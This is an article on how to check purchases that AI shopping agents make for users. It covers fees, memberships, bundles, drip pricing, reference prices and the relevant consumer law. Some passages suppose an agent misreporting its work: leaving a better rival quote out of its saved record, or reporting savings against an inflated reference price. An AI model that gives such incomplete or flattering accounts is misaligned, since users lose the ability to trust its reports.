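Suppose the seller promises buyers 20% of an item's value to them, and the buyer requires 20%. The seller's agent estimates that a pair of headphones is worth $150 to this buyer, so it asks 0.8 × $150 = $120. The buyer's agent estimates $140 and will pay at most 0.8 × $140 = $112. There is no sale, even though the seller promised the share the buyer wanted. If the estimates were swapped, the seller's agent would ask $112, the buyer's agent would accept up to $120, and the sale would go through.

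Either side could close the $8 gap by changing its terms. A buyer who settled for 14% would accept $120, and a seller who promised 26% would ask $111. But if the agent doesn't buy, there is no receipt, so a user who checks only completed purchases would never learn that they missed out on the headphones over a small disagreement.

In Xie's model, whether the seller can still make the sale by proving that its price is fair depends on what it proves. Proof of the data that the seller had can change the buyer's estimate. For example, if the seller shows that people with similar needs keep these headphones for years, the buyer's agent might raise its estimate to $150. Its limit would then rise to $120, and the sale would go through.

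Proof of the pricing rule that the seller ran protects the buyer from a seller that promises to follow one rule and then charges as much as it can. Here, it shows that the $120 came from the promised 20% rule, and that the seller didn't add something because the buyer seemed to be in a hurry. The sale still fails, because $120 is above the buyer's $112 limit.

A seller could therefore offer valid proof of one and still leave the buyer uninformed. A shop might prove that it used only purchase records and no chat logs, without revealing whether those records raised the price. Or it might prove that it followed its declared rule, even though that rule adds 10% for customers who never compare prices. Neither proof establishes what the headphones are worth to the buyer.

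For a price check, the pricing rule would be the more useful of the two if the shop disclosed it as well as proving that it had been run. The user could enter another buyer's details and calculate what that person would have paid at the same moment, which a receipt doesn't show. Shops are unlikely to publish their pricing rules, but they might let an auditor run them in confidence.

Xie expects sellers to supply too little proof in many cases, because they pay for it while buyers get part of the benefit. But the seller's gain can exceed the cost of the proof. In one calculated example, being able to prove restraint leads the seller to commit to it, and the buyer responds by lowering the required share from 25% to 5%. The seller's payoff rises by about 29% before the cost of the proof. Xie picked the numbers to show that this outcome is possible, so the example doesn't show how common it would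 be.

### Why the same page shows another price later

Suppose the kettle's public price is $80 when the agent buys it. An offer inside the assistant takes off 20%, which leaves $64, and the user's store card takes off another 5%, so the agent pays $60.80. The discounts are worth $19.20. Overnight, the shop cuts its public price by $8, and the next morning the user opens the shop's page in a browser and sees $72. The agent would seem to have saved only $11.20, and the user can't work out the real saving from the page.

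The browser's request differs from the agent's in nearly everything that could affect the price. It comes at a different time, it doesn't identify an AI company, and it may lack the linked account, the store card and the description of what the user wanted. Having the agent repeat its search may not work either, because a code may have expired or the assistant may not show the offer again.

The agent therefore has to save the evidence when it buys.

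| What to save | What it can settle later |
|---|---|
| The signed-out price on the shop's public page | How far the quote differed from an ordinary visitor's price |
| Each discount and each rejected code | Whether the agent missed a discount that the user could have had |
| The offer's conditions, such as a membership or a certain card | Whether another buyer could have got the same price |
| The time the offer expires | Whether the price was still available when the user checked |
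| What the agent told the shop about the user | Which personal details could have affected the price |
| The final total | Whether a discount disappeared before payment |

UCP already provides some of this. Under its *Discount Extension*, a shop that supports discounts lists each one it applied, with its name and amount. The shop marks a discount as provisional if it still has to verify the claim behind it, such as that the buyer has a store card. When the shop rejects a code, it can give the reason, for example that the code has expired or that the user isn't signed in. Not being signed in would count against the agent if the user had an account that the agent hadn't used.

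But the list covers only reductions. If a shop raises the kettle's starting price from $80 to $84 for one user and then takes 5% off, the agent receives a total of $79.80 and a discount of $4.20, but the user has saved only 20 cents compared with an ordinary visitor. The saved public price is the only item in the table that would reveal this.

UCP requires the agent to identify its company in every request, so the agent can't get an ordinary visitor's quote just by leaving out the user's account. To get the public price, it has to load the shop's public page at the same moment, preferably in two signed-out sessions, though some shops block automated browsers.

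The agent should also save any notice that came with the price. New York's label for prices based on personal data is meant for a person to read, but a price that one program sends to another may never appear on a screen. State officials wouldn't tell Swant how the law applies to purchases made this way.

All of this leaves the agent in control of the evidence about its own work. UCP partly addresses this by letting shops sign messages with a key that anyone can check against the shop's public profile. A signed quote would show that the agent hadn't altered the price afterwards, but not whether it had left a better quote from another shop out of the record.

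## What did the purchase cost once fees, shipping, bundles and memberships are counted?

The total that an agent records at checkout is what the seller charged for the order, which can differ from what the order cost the user. A membership bought in March may have paid for the delivery, the loyalty points may take $2 off the next order, and some of the coffee may go stale before anyone drinks it. The benchmark price often leaves out charges too, so the user has to calculate both costs in the same way before comparing them.

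### The total-cost formula

The total cost is everything the buyer pays for a purchase, less discounts and rewards. Dividing it by the quantity the buyer will use makes packs of different sizes comparable:

total cost per usable unit = (item price + shipping + mandatory fees + tax + share of membership − coupons − cashback − value of points) ÷ usable quantity

| Term | Where the figure comes from | Who might leave it out |
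|---|---|---|
| Item price | The receipt | Nobody, though a delivery app may have raised it |
| Shipping | The receipt | Trackers that record prices without delivery |
| Mandatory fees | The checkout page or the receipt | Sellers that add them at the last step |
| Tax | The receipt | American shops, on their product pages |
| Share of membership | The annual fee and the number of orders | A shop that advertises free delivery |
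| Coupons | The receipt | Trackers that miss them |
| Cashback | The cashback account, once the money arrives | The shop, if another company pays it |
| Value of points | The loyalty account and the user's own plans | An agent that checks out as a guest |
| Usable quantity | The pack size and the user's habits | Almost everyone |

In an invented example, an agent orders 100 coffee capsules for $40, plus $6 shipping, a $2 handling fee and $3 tax, and applies a $5 coupon. The receipt shows $46. Cashback of $1 and points worth $1 reduce the total cost to $44, or 44 cents a capsule. If 20 capsules go stale, each one the user drinks costs 55 cents. A box of 60 with a total cost of $30 costs 50 cents a capsule, so the agent chose well if the household uses all 100 capsules but badly if it wastes 20.

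The total on the receipt already includes the coupon discount, so a user who starts from that total shouldn't subtract the coupon again. Tax causes a similar mistake. An American who compares an $86.40 receipt with an $80 price on a chart will seem to have overpaid by $6.40, but the difference is 8% sales tax.

*Unfair commercial practices* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, defines the "total price" as the charges a buyer can't avoid and the "final price" as that amount plus any optional extras the buyer chose. A receipt shows the final price. If it is £12 above the total price, the agent probably added something optional, such as gift wrapping or insurance, and the user can check whether they wanted it.

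Even the item price can include a charge for something else, such as delivery. In July 2026, three US senators wrote to the FTC about food delivery apps. Their letter, reprinted in DoingItLocal's *Blumenthal, Luján, & Wyden Demand FTC Action on Hidden Delivery Fees* (2026), cites a New York Times comparison in which Uber Eats charged 91% more than a nearby Subway for the same order. The senators attribute the gap to marked-up prices as well as fees and call it price gouging, though part of the extra money pays for delivery.

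The app's markup is hard to check because the receipt doesn't list it separately. If a sandwich costs $10 at the counter and $12 in the app, plus $7 in fees, delivery appears to cost $7 on the receipt but actually costs $9.

### A membership the user has already paid for

Suppose an agent can buy the same water filter from two stores, A and B. Store B delivers free to members, who pay $139 a year, and the agent's user orders from it 40 times a year.

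| | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Item price | $48.00 | $54.00 |
| Shipping | $7.99 | $0.00 |
| Paid at checkout | $55.99 | $54.00 |
| Share of the membership ($139 ÷ 40) | $0.00 | $3.48 |
| Cost including that share | $55.99 | $57.48 |

Store B is $1.99 cheaper at checkout and $1.49 dearer once the membership fee is spread over the orders.

The user should use the $54 figure to judge the agent's choice on this order, because they paid the $139 months ago and wouldn't have got any of it back by ordering from Store A. An agent that avoided Store B because of the $57.48 figure would have wasted $1.99.

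The $57.48 is useful for a different decision, whether to keep buying from Store B and renew the membership. If all 40 orders had these prices, a year would cost 40 × $54 + $139 = $2,299 at Store B and $2,239.60 at Store A. Store B saves $1.99 per order before the membership fee, so the membership would pay for itself only from the 70th order ($139 ÷ $1.99 is just under 70).

A yearly total is also harder to distort than a cost per order. If the agent splits the same shopping into 80 orders instead of 40, the membership fee per order falls from $3.48 to $1.74, although the user still pays $139 for the membership and gets the same goods.

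Many memberships include things unrelated to shopping, such as films. If this user would pay $60 a year for the films alone, only $79 of the fee is for delivery. This purchase's share of the fee then drops to $1.98, and Store B costs $55.98, one cent less than Store A. Someone who values the films at $50 would find Store A cheaper, so the share is too uncertain to settle a difference of a dollar or two.

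If the user wasn't a member and the agent signed them up to get free delivery, the $139 fee counts toward this order, bringing its cost to $193. The membership might still save money for someone who orders often enough, but the user should make that decision, since it commits them to spending far more than the price of a water filter. A free trial avoids the fee only if someone cancels it in time.

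### Whole baskets instead of single items

A flat delivery charge raises the same difficulty within one order, because no calculation can establish how much of the charge is for each item. The CMA describes an online homeware shop that charges £5.99 for delivery, however many items the customer buys. A £25 lamp costs £30.99 delivered, and adding plates for £30 brings the order to £60.99.

Now add an invented second shop that sells the lamp for £22 and the plates for £34, with £4 delivery.

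| Where the agent buys | Items | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the first shop | £55 | £5.99 | £60.99 |
| Both from the second shop | £56 | £4.00 | £60.00 |
| Each item where it is cheapest | £52 | £9.99 | £61.99 |

An agent that bought each item at its lowest price would have paid the most in total. If the agent bought both items from the second shop, a user checking item by item would think it had overpaid by £4 for the plates, even though this was the cheapest way to buy both.

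Free-delivery thresholds can make a sensible purchase look careless. Suppose a shop charges £4.99 for delivery on orders below £40, and the user's shopping comes to £36. With delivery, the order costs £40.99. If the agent adds a £5 pair of socks, delivery is free and the order costs £41. The user may be annoyed to find socks they never asked for, but adding them raised the total by only a penny.

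Bundles need the same treatment. The FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*, a staff guide for businesses, gives the example of a music venue that sells a ticket for $150 and a VIP package, with drinks and an appetizer, for $200. If the bar sells those drinks and the appetizer separately for $70, there are at least three ways to calculate what the ticket in the package cost.

| Method | Ticket | Food and drink |
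|---|---|---|
| Give the ticket its usual price | $150.00 | $50.00 |
| Give the food and drink their usual price | $130.00 | $70.00 |
| Divide the $200 in proportion to the usual prices | $136.36 | $63.64 |

Each pair adds up to $200, and nothing about the sale favors one pair over another. An agent's maker could report a $20 saving on the ticket by using the $130 figure, and a critic could deny that saving by using $150.

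Both could avoid arguing over how to split the $200 by starting from what the user wanted. A user who wanted everything would have paid $220 for the parts, so the package saved them $20. One who wanted only the concert paid $50 too much. If the drinks alone cost $40, a user who wanted just the drinks and the ticket could have bought them separately for $190, which is $10 less than the package.

A bundle may also offer no discount. In another of the CMA's examples, a hotel charges £20 a person for afternoon tea and £15 for a glass of champagne, and advertises a champagne tea for two at £70, the same price as two teas and two glasses bought separately.

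The user should compare a flight and hotel package with the cheapest separate bookings of the same flight and room, made at the same time. A low price for the room alone doesn't show that the package was expensive, because the flight may have been cheaper than usual.

### Points, subscriptions and smaller packs

A shop may describe 1,000 points as worth $10, but their value to the user depends on whether they ever spend them. A reasonable estimate is

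value of points = money they would save on something the user would buy anyway × chance of using them before they expire

Suppose an agent pays $84 at a shop that gives $10 in points, when another shop charged $80 and gave none. If the user is certain to spend the points, the purchase cost $74. If there is a 60% chance the user will spend them, they are worth $6 and the purchase cost $78. For a user who never redeems points, it cost $84, and the agent should have bought from the other shop. An agent can't choose well between these offers unless it knows something about the user's habits or asks.

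Cashback lowers the cost of a purchase, but it often arrives weeks later, and the company paying it can reject the claim. Checking the account is safer than relying on the amount the agent announced.

Discounts for repeat deliveries are harder to judge because the receipt covers only the first delivery. Suppose detergent costs $30, or $25.50 with a 15% discount for subscribing. The agent subscribes and saves $4.50. If the user forgets to cancel and receives a second bottle they have no use for, they lose $25.50. The discount is worth taking only if the chance of an unwanted second bottle is below $4.50 ÷ $25.50, or about 18%. To check such a purchase, the user needs the card statement from a month or two later as well as the receipt.

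If a contract has a minimum term, the cost is the sum of all the payments the buyer has agreed to make. The CMA's *Providing clear and accurate information about prices* gives the example of a gym that charges £70 a month for 12 months plus a £30 joining fee, for a total of £870. An agent that told its user the membership cost £70 would understate the cost by £800.

The quantity can also change while the price stays the same. If a shop replaces a 16-ounce bag of coffee with a 14-ounce bag and still charges $5, the price per ounce rises 14%, from 31.3 to 35.7 cents. If the shop keeps the same product page, a price-history chart will show a flat line at $5.

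### What happens when buyers see a fee late

Some sellers show a low price first and add mandatory fees as the buyer moves towards payment, which is called drip pricing. The ticket resale site StubHub tested its effect on a very large scale, and Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

Until August 2015, StubHub's listed prices included all fees. In an experiment from 19 to 31 August, it randomly assigned half of its US visitors to see prices without fees. These visitors learned of the buyer's fee, about 15% of the ticket price, only at checkout, after choosing a ticket. Several million people took part without being told. Both groups faced the same sellers and the same final prices, so the timing of the fee explains the difference in their behavior.

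| Outcome | Effect of showing the fee late |
|---|---|
| Visitors who clicked on a ticket | 19% more |
| Share who bought after reaching the checkout page | 45% lower |
| Visitors who bought at least once | 14% more |
| Average spending per buyer | 5% more |
| Revenue per visitor | 21% more |

Many people left when they saw the fee, but too few to offset the larger number who had got that far. Those who saw the fee late also went back to look at other listings more often, which suggests that they had trouble comparing prices.

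Spending per buyer rose because people chose better seats, especially in the first four rows. This rise accounted for at least 28% of the extra revenue. The true share is probably higher, because showing the fee late also brought in buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing, and they probably chose cheaper tickets, which pulled the average down.

Experience helped only a little. Among people who had visited the site at least ten times, showing fees late still raised revenue by 15%. These visitors may have differed from newcomers in income or other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much people learn.

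An earlier StubHub test gave similar results. In 2012, the company showed full prices from the start for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, though with so few matches the difference could be due to chance. After the 2015 experiment, StubHub switched its whole site to showing fees only at checkout.

A price check would miss part of the effect of leaving fees out of listed prices. A buyer who meant to spend $100 but ended up with a $115 ticket in the second row paid the going price for that seat, so the check would show no overpayment. The buyer got a better view for the money, but might have chosen a cheaper seat if the listings had shown the full price.

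### Do agents compare final totals?

An agent could do better than StubHub's human visitors because it doesn't get tired of going back to the listings. It could take every promising offer as far as the checkout page before choosing. But an agent that ranks offers by the first price it finds will repeat the visitors' mistake on every order.

Suppose one site lists a ticket at $100 and adds 15% at checkout, and another lists an equivalent seat at $108 with all fees included. An agent that compares only the listed prices chooses the $100 ticket, and the user pays $115, $7 more than for the other seat.

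Visa's test of shopping agents scored whether they made suitable purchases, not whether they compared complete totals. To check this, a tester could have an agent state a total for each offer it considers, and at the same moment take each offer to the last page before payment to see the actual total. The tester should count how often the agent's totals are wrong and, separately, how often the errors change which offer is cheapest. These counts can differ, because an agent that forgets 8% sales tax on every offer gets every total wrong but still picks the cheapest, while one that forgets a single site's $15 fee may get nearly every total right and still pick a more expensive offer.

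### What sellers must show at the start

The US federal rule on showing full prices covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. The FTC first proposed a rule for businesses in general, then issued this narrower one fourteen months later, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging* explains. The rule took effect on 12 May 2025.

When a business covered by the rule displays a price, it must include every mandatory fee it can calculate. In the FTC guide's example, a resort that charges $199 a night plus a $39 resort fee must display $238. A fee that the hotel removes only if a guest notices and objects still counts as mandatory. The business can leave taxes, shipping and optional extras out of the displayed price if it discloses them before asking for payment. If only members of a rewards programme get a discount, the most prominent price must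 be the one open to everybody. This makes hotel prices more useful as benchmarks, because any buyer should be able to get the main price on the page.

The FTC has enforced the rule against StubHub, which agreed in April 2026 to pay $10 million (National Law Review's *FTC Announces StubHub Refunding $10MM in Fees to Consumers*, 2026). StubHub disagreed with the agency's view of the case and said it concerned only three days in May 2025, when some listings may have left out fees (Fox Business' *StubHub reaches settlement to refund $10 million to customers over 'deceptive' pricing*). The travel app Hopper is to pay $35 million to settle an FTC complaint about fees (Law360's *Travel App Hopper To Pay $35M To Settle FTC Fee Complaint*).

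This rule doesn't protect Americans who order a kettle or a pizza, although misleading prices can still break the broader law against deceptive practices, and some states have stricter rules. The FTC is considering a separate rule for delivery apps, and in their letter the senators urged it to go ahead (Gorge News Center's *Wyden, Colleagues Demand Action on Hidden Price-Gouging Delivery Fees* (2026)).

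Britain's ban on drip pricing has applied since April 2025 and covers the whole economy.

| Charge | US tickets and lodging | UK purchases in general |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory booking, service or resort fee | In the first price | In the first price |
| Tax | May appear later | In the first price |
| Delivery the buyer can't avoid | May appear later | In the first price, or in a running total for the basket |
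| Optional extras | May appear later | May appear separately |

If a British seller can't calculate a charge in advance, it must give buyers the information to work it out. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, or £300,000 if that is more, and order it to compensate customers.

The CMA has used these powers several times this year. It fined the AA and BSM driving schools £4.2 million over a mandatory £3 booking fee, according to Music Business Worldwide's *StubHub fined $1.2M by UK market watchdog over hidden fees*. In June, it fined StubHub's UK business £889,200 and ordered refunds to 51,350 customers, averaging £10.33 per transaction. It also fined the retailer Marks Electrical £720,000 for opting customers into extra charges without their express consent (Mondaq's *Another Costly Penalty As CMA Continues Its Drip Pricing Crackdown*). An agent that fails to untick a box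 could add a charge of that kind to its user's bill.

Some sites may still be adding fees late in the purchase despite the ban. On 19 November, the CMA (2026) provisionally found that the ticket site viagogo had added taxes and booking fees late in the purchase on three websites and was still doing so on one of them. Viagogo can respond before the CMA makes a final decision.

In the European Union, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires online sellers to give the total price, including taxes and delivery, before the buyer places an order. Buyers don't owe extra charges that the seller failed to disclose, and they can reclaim payments for extras added by a pre-ticked box. A user there can compare the receipt with the last page shown before the order and ask for the difference back if the receipt is higher.

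These differences determine how much work a price check takes. In Britain, the price of a rival offer on a search page should already include tax and unavoidable fees, so the user can usually compare it directly with the receipt. In the United States, the user often has to put the rival product in a cart and enter an address to see its full price. Sellers in these places don't have to work out a membership's cost per order or whether the buyer will ever spend the points.

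British law may also apply to the agent's maker. The CMA holds price comparison sites responsible for the prices they present, even though another company sells the product. The same reasoning could easily apply to a company whose agent recommends a £100 ticket in a chat and leaves out the £15 fee.

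## Does a reported saving mean anything?

An agent may tell its user how much a purchase saved as well as what it cost. The cost is on the receipt, apart from the corrections for fees and memberships. The saving also depends on a reference price, which is the "was", "list" or "typical" price from which the seller or the agent subtracts the price paid. Whoever reports the saving can usually choose the reference price.

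### One purchase and four reference prices

Suppose an agent buys a coffee grinder for $80, including delivery. The usual calculation is

saving = (reference price − price paid) ÷ reference price

| Reference price | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's list price | $160 | 50% saved |
| Median price over the last 90 days | $88 | 9% saved |
| Lowest price of the previous 30 days | $76 | 5% more paid |
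| Cheapest rival at that moment | $79 | 1% more paid |

The median is the middle price, so the grinder cost more than $88 about half the time and less the other half. All four results can be true at once, so the agent's maker could advertise the 50% while an annoyed user complained about the 5%.

The $79 price is the best of the four for judging the agent's search, because the user could have bought the grinder at that price at that moment. If the rival's terms match, the agent wasted $1. The $76 offer would count against the agent only if it already had the task when that price was available. Compared with the $88 price, $80 was a fairly good price for this grinder. The $160 price is of very little use to the user unless people pay it.

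A product page rarely shows whether buyers actually pay the list price. The *Amazon Subscribe and Save complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over repeat deliveries, cites Amazon's definition of a list price as the suggested retail price that a manufacturer, supplier or seller provides. So a seller can supply a list price that makes its own price look low. According to ClassAction.org's *Prime Day Lawsuit Alleges Four-Day Amazon Event Is ‘Rife with Fake Sales’*, Amazon shows a crossed-out list price if customers bought the product on Amazon at or above that price within at least the last 90 days. That condition should rule out a price nobody paid, but as reported, it doesn't specify how many customers must have paid it.

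### What does Amazon's 20% mean?

Amazon claims that customers who use auto-buy, which orders an item once its price falls to a target, "are saving on average 20% per purchase". It doesn't say what price the saving is measured against, how many purchases the average covers or over what period. PPC Land (2026) traces the claim to an announcement in November 2025, so it's a year old.

The missing reference price could change the figure greatly. Suppose an item has a list price of $125 and a 90-day median price of $90. It costs $100 when a customer sets up the request, and the assistant later buys it for $80. The saving is 36% compared with the list price, 20% compared with the price on the day of the request, or 11% compared with the median.

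Even with a stated reference price, the average would largely reflect the targets customers chose. One of Amazon's sample commands is "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off." If every customer used that command, the average saving would be at least 30%, because the assistant wouldn't buy anything at a smaller discount. EcomCrew, a trade site for online sellers, takes the 20% as a sign that auto-buy users are bargain hunters who are willing to wait.

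The average also leaves out requests that never lead to a purchase. In an invented example, 100 customers each want a different item that costs $100 today, and each asks the assistant to buy it if the price falls to $80 within six months. The price reaches $80 for 40 of them. The other 60 requests expire, and those customers buy the item themselves for $105.

| Outcome | Customers | Price paid | Saving against $100 |
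|---|---|---|---|
| The price reached the target | 40 | $80 | 20% |
| The request expired | 60 | $105 | −5% |
| Everyone | 100 | $95 on average | 5% |

A company that counts only completed auto-buy orders would report a 20% saving, although the function saved these customers 5% on average and some of them waited half a year. Amazon's 20% may well count only completed orders. "To Buy or Not to Buy", the paper on the fare-prediction program Hamlet, avoids this problem by also reporting the average saving for all passengers, which was far smaller than the average for those who could gain by waiting.

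The reported saving also depends on when customers set their target prices. Suppose an item's price alternates between $80 and $100 every week. People who look in a cheap week buy it immediately. People who look in an expensive week set an auto-buy order at $80 and get it within days. Every auto-buy order then shows a 20% saving. These customers did save $20 compared with buying at once, but $80 is an ordinary price for the item because it costs that much half the time.

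The average discount per purchase can also differ from the share of money saved. If a customer gets a $20 T-shirt for $10 and $200 headphones for $190, the average of the two discounts is 27.5%, but the customer has saved $20 on goods worth $220 at their reference prices, or 9%.

When the user sets a percentage target, the reference price can also determine whether the agent buys. A user who asks for the coffee grinder at "30% off" might mean 30% off its usual price of $88, or $61.60. If the agent takes 30% off the $160 list price instead, its target is $112, so it could buy the grinder at once for $88 and report a saving of 45%. A target in dollars, such as Amazon's other example of a T-shirt at "$15 or less", avoids this problem.

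The travel app Hopper claims to have saved travellers over $100 million. That figure depends on what they would have paid without its predictions, which nobody observed.

Repeat orders add another difficulty because the reference price can rise between deliveries. Stritmatter, one of the law firms suing Amazon over its Subscribe & Save programme, alleges that Amazon attracts subscribers with artificial discounts and then sharply raises the price of later shipments. If detergent costs $20 and subscribers get 15% off, the first bottle costs $17. If the ordinary price then rises to $25, the next bottle costs $21.25. An agent that reorders the detergent could accurately report that the saving has grown from $3 to $3.75, even though its user pays $4.25 more.

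### What American sellers may call a saving

Under the FTC's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1967), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a seller can advertise a "was" price if it openly offered the product at that price, in good faith and on a regular basis, for "a reasonably substantial period of time". Federal guidance sets no fixed number of days, and the seller doesn't need to have made any sales at that price.

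In the FTC's example of a false bargain, a shop normally sells a pen for $7.50. The owner raises the price to $10 for a few days, knowing that almost nobody will buy, then goes back to $7.50 and advertises the pen as "Were $10, Now Only $7.50!"

A discount from a list price is likely to mislead if the list price is well above the highest price at which shops in the area make substantial sales. The $160 for the coffee grinder would be a fair reference if the main local shops sold plenty of grinders at that price, but a deceptive one if nearly everyone charged about $88. The FTC treats comparisons with competitors' prices similarly. A shop can't advertise a $7.50 pen as having a "Retail Value" of $15 if only a few small suburban shops charge that much. An agent that measured its savings against the most expensive seller it could find would be doing much the same thing.

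Two customers sued Amazon in September 2025 over its Prime Day sale. They object to percentages such as "44% off" (*Armstrong v Amazon complaint*, 2025), which they claim Amazon calculated from "fictional" list prices (CBS News' *Amazon Prime Day is "rife with fake sales," lawsuit alleges*). One example is wireless headphones with a list price of $179.95 that, according to the complaint, typically sold for $130 to $160 (Eagle San Antonio's *Proposed class action lawsuit targets Amazon over Prime Day deals*).

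At 44% off, the headphones cost about $101. If the plaintiffs are right about the usual price, the buyer still saved between 22% and 37%. An inflated list price can make a real discount look larger, or make it seem there is a discount when there is none, so an error in the 44% figure doesn't by itself show that the purchase was bad.

Popular Information's *Lawsuit alleges Prime Day is a fraud* describes an air fryer that Amazon sold for $119.99 and advertised as 33% off a list price of $179.99. According to the price tracker CamelCamelCamel, the price had never been $179.99 until just before Prime Day, and it had been $119.99 or less at some point in every month since the previous November. The tracker can miss prices, but Macy's, Best Buy, Kohl's and Wayfair were also selling the air fryer for $119.99, so the saving compared with any of those shops was zero.

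### The European 30-day rule

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/6/EC* (1998), as amended in 2019, requires a shop that announces a price reduction to state, as the reference price, the lowest price it charged in a period of at least 30 days before the reduction. Member states can make different rules for food and other goods that spoil quickly, and can allow a shorter period for products that have been on the market for less than 30 days. They can also let a shop that cuts a price in stages use the price from before the first cut.

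The German discounter Aldi Süd printed the lowest price of the previous 30 days in its brochures but calculated its discounts from a different price. It advertised bananas at €1.29 a kilo with "−23%", measured from the €1.69 it had charged the day before, although they had also cost €1.29 three weeks earlier. A consumer association sued, and the German court asked the EU's highest court whether the discount had to be calculated from the 30-day lowest price.

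In September 2024, that court ruled that a shop must calculate an advertised percentage from the 30-day low (Court of Justice's *A price reduction announced in an advertisement must be calculated* (2024)). The bananas' sale price and 30-day low were both €1.29, so the saving was zero. The Landgericht Düsseldorf, the regional court that had asked the question, then ruled against Aldi. ECC Nederland's *Price discounts in ads*, advice from a consumer centre, adds that a sale price can't equal or exceed the 30-day low. If a European shop had sold the coffee grinder for €76 within the last 30 days, it couldn't advertise €80 as a reduction.

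Printing the 30-day price somewhere on the page isn't enough either. PTA IN LOVE's *Rabatte* reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against a discounter that advertised coffee at 36% off (€4.44 instead of €6.99) and gave the 30-day price only in small print at the bottom of the page.

Shops can still compare their price with a manufacturer's recommended price, and German courts are now deciding when that counts as announcing a reduction. Aldi advertised a can of Red Bull for €0.99 with "−23%" next to a crossed-out recommended price of €1.29. The appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Düsseldorf (2025), accepted that merely mentioning a recommended price doesn't trigger the 30-day rule. But it held that this brochure did announce a reduction, because Aldi promised brands "even cheaper", put the percentage in a red box, and mixed such offers with real cuts to its own prices on the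 same page. The letters "UVP", which mark a recommended price in Germany, were so small that many readers would miss them.

The judges relied on their own experience, without a survey, to decide how shoppers would read the brochure. German law allows this for advertising aimed at everyone, but the ruling doesn't measure how many people the brochure misled or how much more they bought. The court let Aldi appeal further because many food retailers advertise in this way. A court in Ingolstadt had allowed a brochure for electrical goods to show a crossed-out recommended price for comparison, but that brochure didn't have the same headlines. In June 2026, the Landgericht Heilbronn (2026) sided with the stricter view and barred a food retailer from advertising a "−56%" discount from a recommended price of €0.89.

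Shops can also get around the 30-day rule by raising prices early. A shop can sell a grinder for €80 until late October, charge €100 for the 30 days before Black Friday, then return to €80 and lawfully announce 20% off. The shop loses a month of sales at €80, so this is more expensive than raising the price for a few days, as in the FTC's example, but some shops may find it worthwhile.

The directive may not cover an agent's own claims about savings, because it defines a trader as someone who sells products or offers them for sale. It applies when Amazon advertises a reduction on a kettle it sells in Europe. But if another company's agent buys the kettle and tells its user "you saved 50%", that company isn't the kettle's seller. Broader laws against misleading customers could still apply to the company, but it would probably be free to choose its reference price.

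### How good are Black Friday discounts?

Consumer groups have checked thousands of sale prices, and their results depend heavily on the reference price they chose. The British group Which? published its largest Black Friday study on 24 November 2026, and Walsh reports the findings in *Just one in five Black Friday deals genuine bargains*. According to the Ukrainian news site Zaxid.net, the researchers collected more than 250,000 prices for 756 products at eight retailers and compared prices in the four weeks around Black Friday 2025 with those in the six months before and after.

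The Spanish consumer group OCU compared this year's Black Friday prices for nearly 3,000 products on 55 websites with the lowest prices from September and October, according to Sur in English's *Black Friday price rises outnumber genuine bargains in consumer group study*.

| Sale price compared with the lowest price at other times | Which?, 2025 sale | OCU, 2026 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 22% | 24% |
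| The same | 44% | 33% |
| Higher | 34% | 43% |

Walsh's "one in five" counts only the products in the top row. Products in the second row were also as cheap during the sale as at any other time that year, so a shopper who bought one then lost nothing on price. Together, the two rows make up 66% of the products in the British study. The other 34% were cheaper at some other time that year, though some of those lower prices came after the sale, so a shopper on Black Friday couldn't have known about them.

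OCU's test uses only earlier prices, so it avoids hindsight, but a two-month low is still a demanding reference because a price that moves up and down at random will be above its recent low on most days. OCU notes that some of the shops with the most price rises had held big promotions in September and October. A higher price in November is evidence of a false discount only if the shop advertised it as a reduction.

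The averages cover products that differ widely. GeekRadar's *What a year of UK prices says about buying a TV* (2026) reports that 51% of the televisions in the Which? study were cheaper outside the sale, compared with 14% of the tablets. John Lewis sold one television for £999 on Black Friday and £749 on Christmas Eve. So an agent that bought a tablet in the sale probably needs less checking than one that bought a television.

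Some "was" prices make a discount look very generous. Currys sold an electric toothbrush for £110 and advertised it as down from £300, a saving of 63%. The following spring, it charged £99.99 for three weeks. Engadget's *November is the month of fake Black Friday tech deals* describes an earlier Which? study of 175 products, which included a robot vacuum that John Lewis advertised at £350, down from £500. John Lewis had charged £500 only since October, and had sold the vacuum for £299 on 29 days in May and June. A comparison with prices over the previous 30 days would probably show a saving of £150, but a comparison over the previous year would show that the buyer paid £51 more than the lowest price.

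Engadget cautions that such patterns don't prove that retailers raised prices on purpose. It also notes that prices may not return to old lows, and gives the example of computer memory, which is expected to stay expensive for years. Last year's low is therefore a poor reference for an agent that buys memory today, even though the record is accurate.

In the United States, Groundwork Collaborative checked 350 Amazon deals from 2024 and 2025. About 30% offered no discount, and about 10% of the products cost more than they had in the month before the sale, according to the Bulgarian site Taralej, which relays a BBC report. Amazon rejects the findings, arguing that the data were inaccurate, the method was wrong and the deals weren't representative of those on its site. Press coverage has sometimes overstated the evidence. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Monday Deals Mostly Fake* (2026), for example, reports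 in its summary only that "some" deals cost more than earlier lows.

Amazon also told the BBC that it had tightened its controls so that almost all of its Black Friday deals in 2026 would match the lowest price of the previous 30 days. Anyone with a price chart can test that promise. But a price that only equals the 30-day low counts as no saving under the European calculation.

### When a list price is useful

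Sellers have a reasonable case for showing list prices. The FTC's guides describe a list price as typically the price at the main shops that aren't discounters. If those shops actually charge $160 for a coffee grinder, that is important information for someone who finds it for $80, and a chart of one discount shop's prices wouldn't show it.

A list price may also be the only reference available, for example for a camera released yesterday, which has no 90-day median price. In the Red Bull case, Aldi argued that it may have no earlier price of its own because about 90% of its products are its own brands and it stocks some branded goods only occasionally. The court wasn't persuaded, because three of the branded products on the same page did have earlier Aldi prices. The argument is stronger for a shop selling a product for the first time.

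German law sensibly lets a shop compare its price with the manufacturer's recommended price only if the manufacturer seriously calculated that price as appropriate for consumers and it is still realistic when the shop cites it. An agent could apply a rough version of this rule by checking whether any large shop currently charges the recommended price. If none does, the agent should leave that price out of its report.

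### What a purchase report has to state

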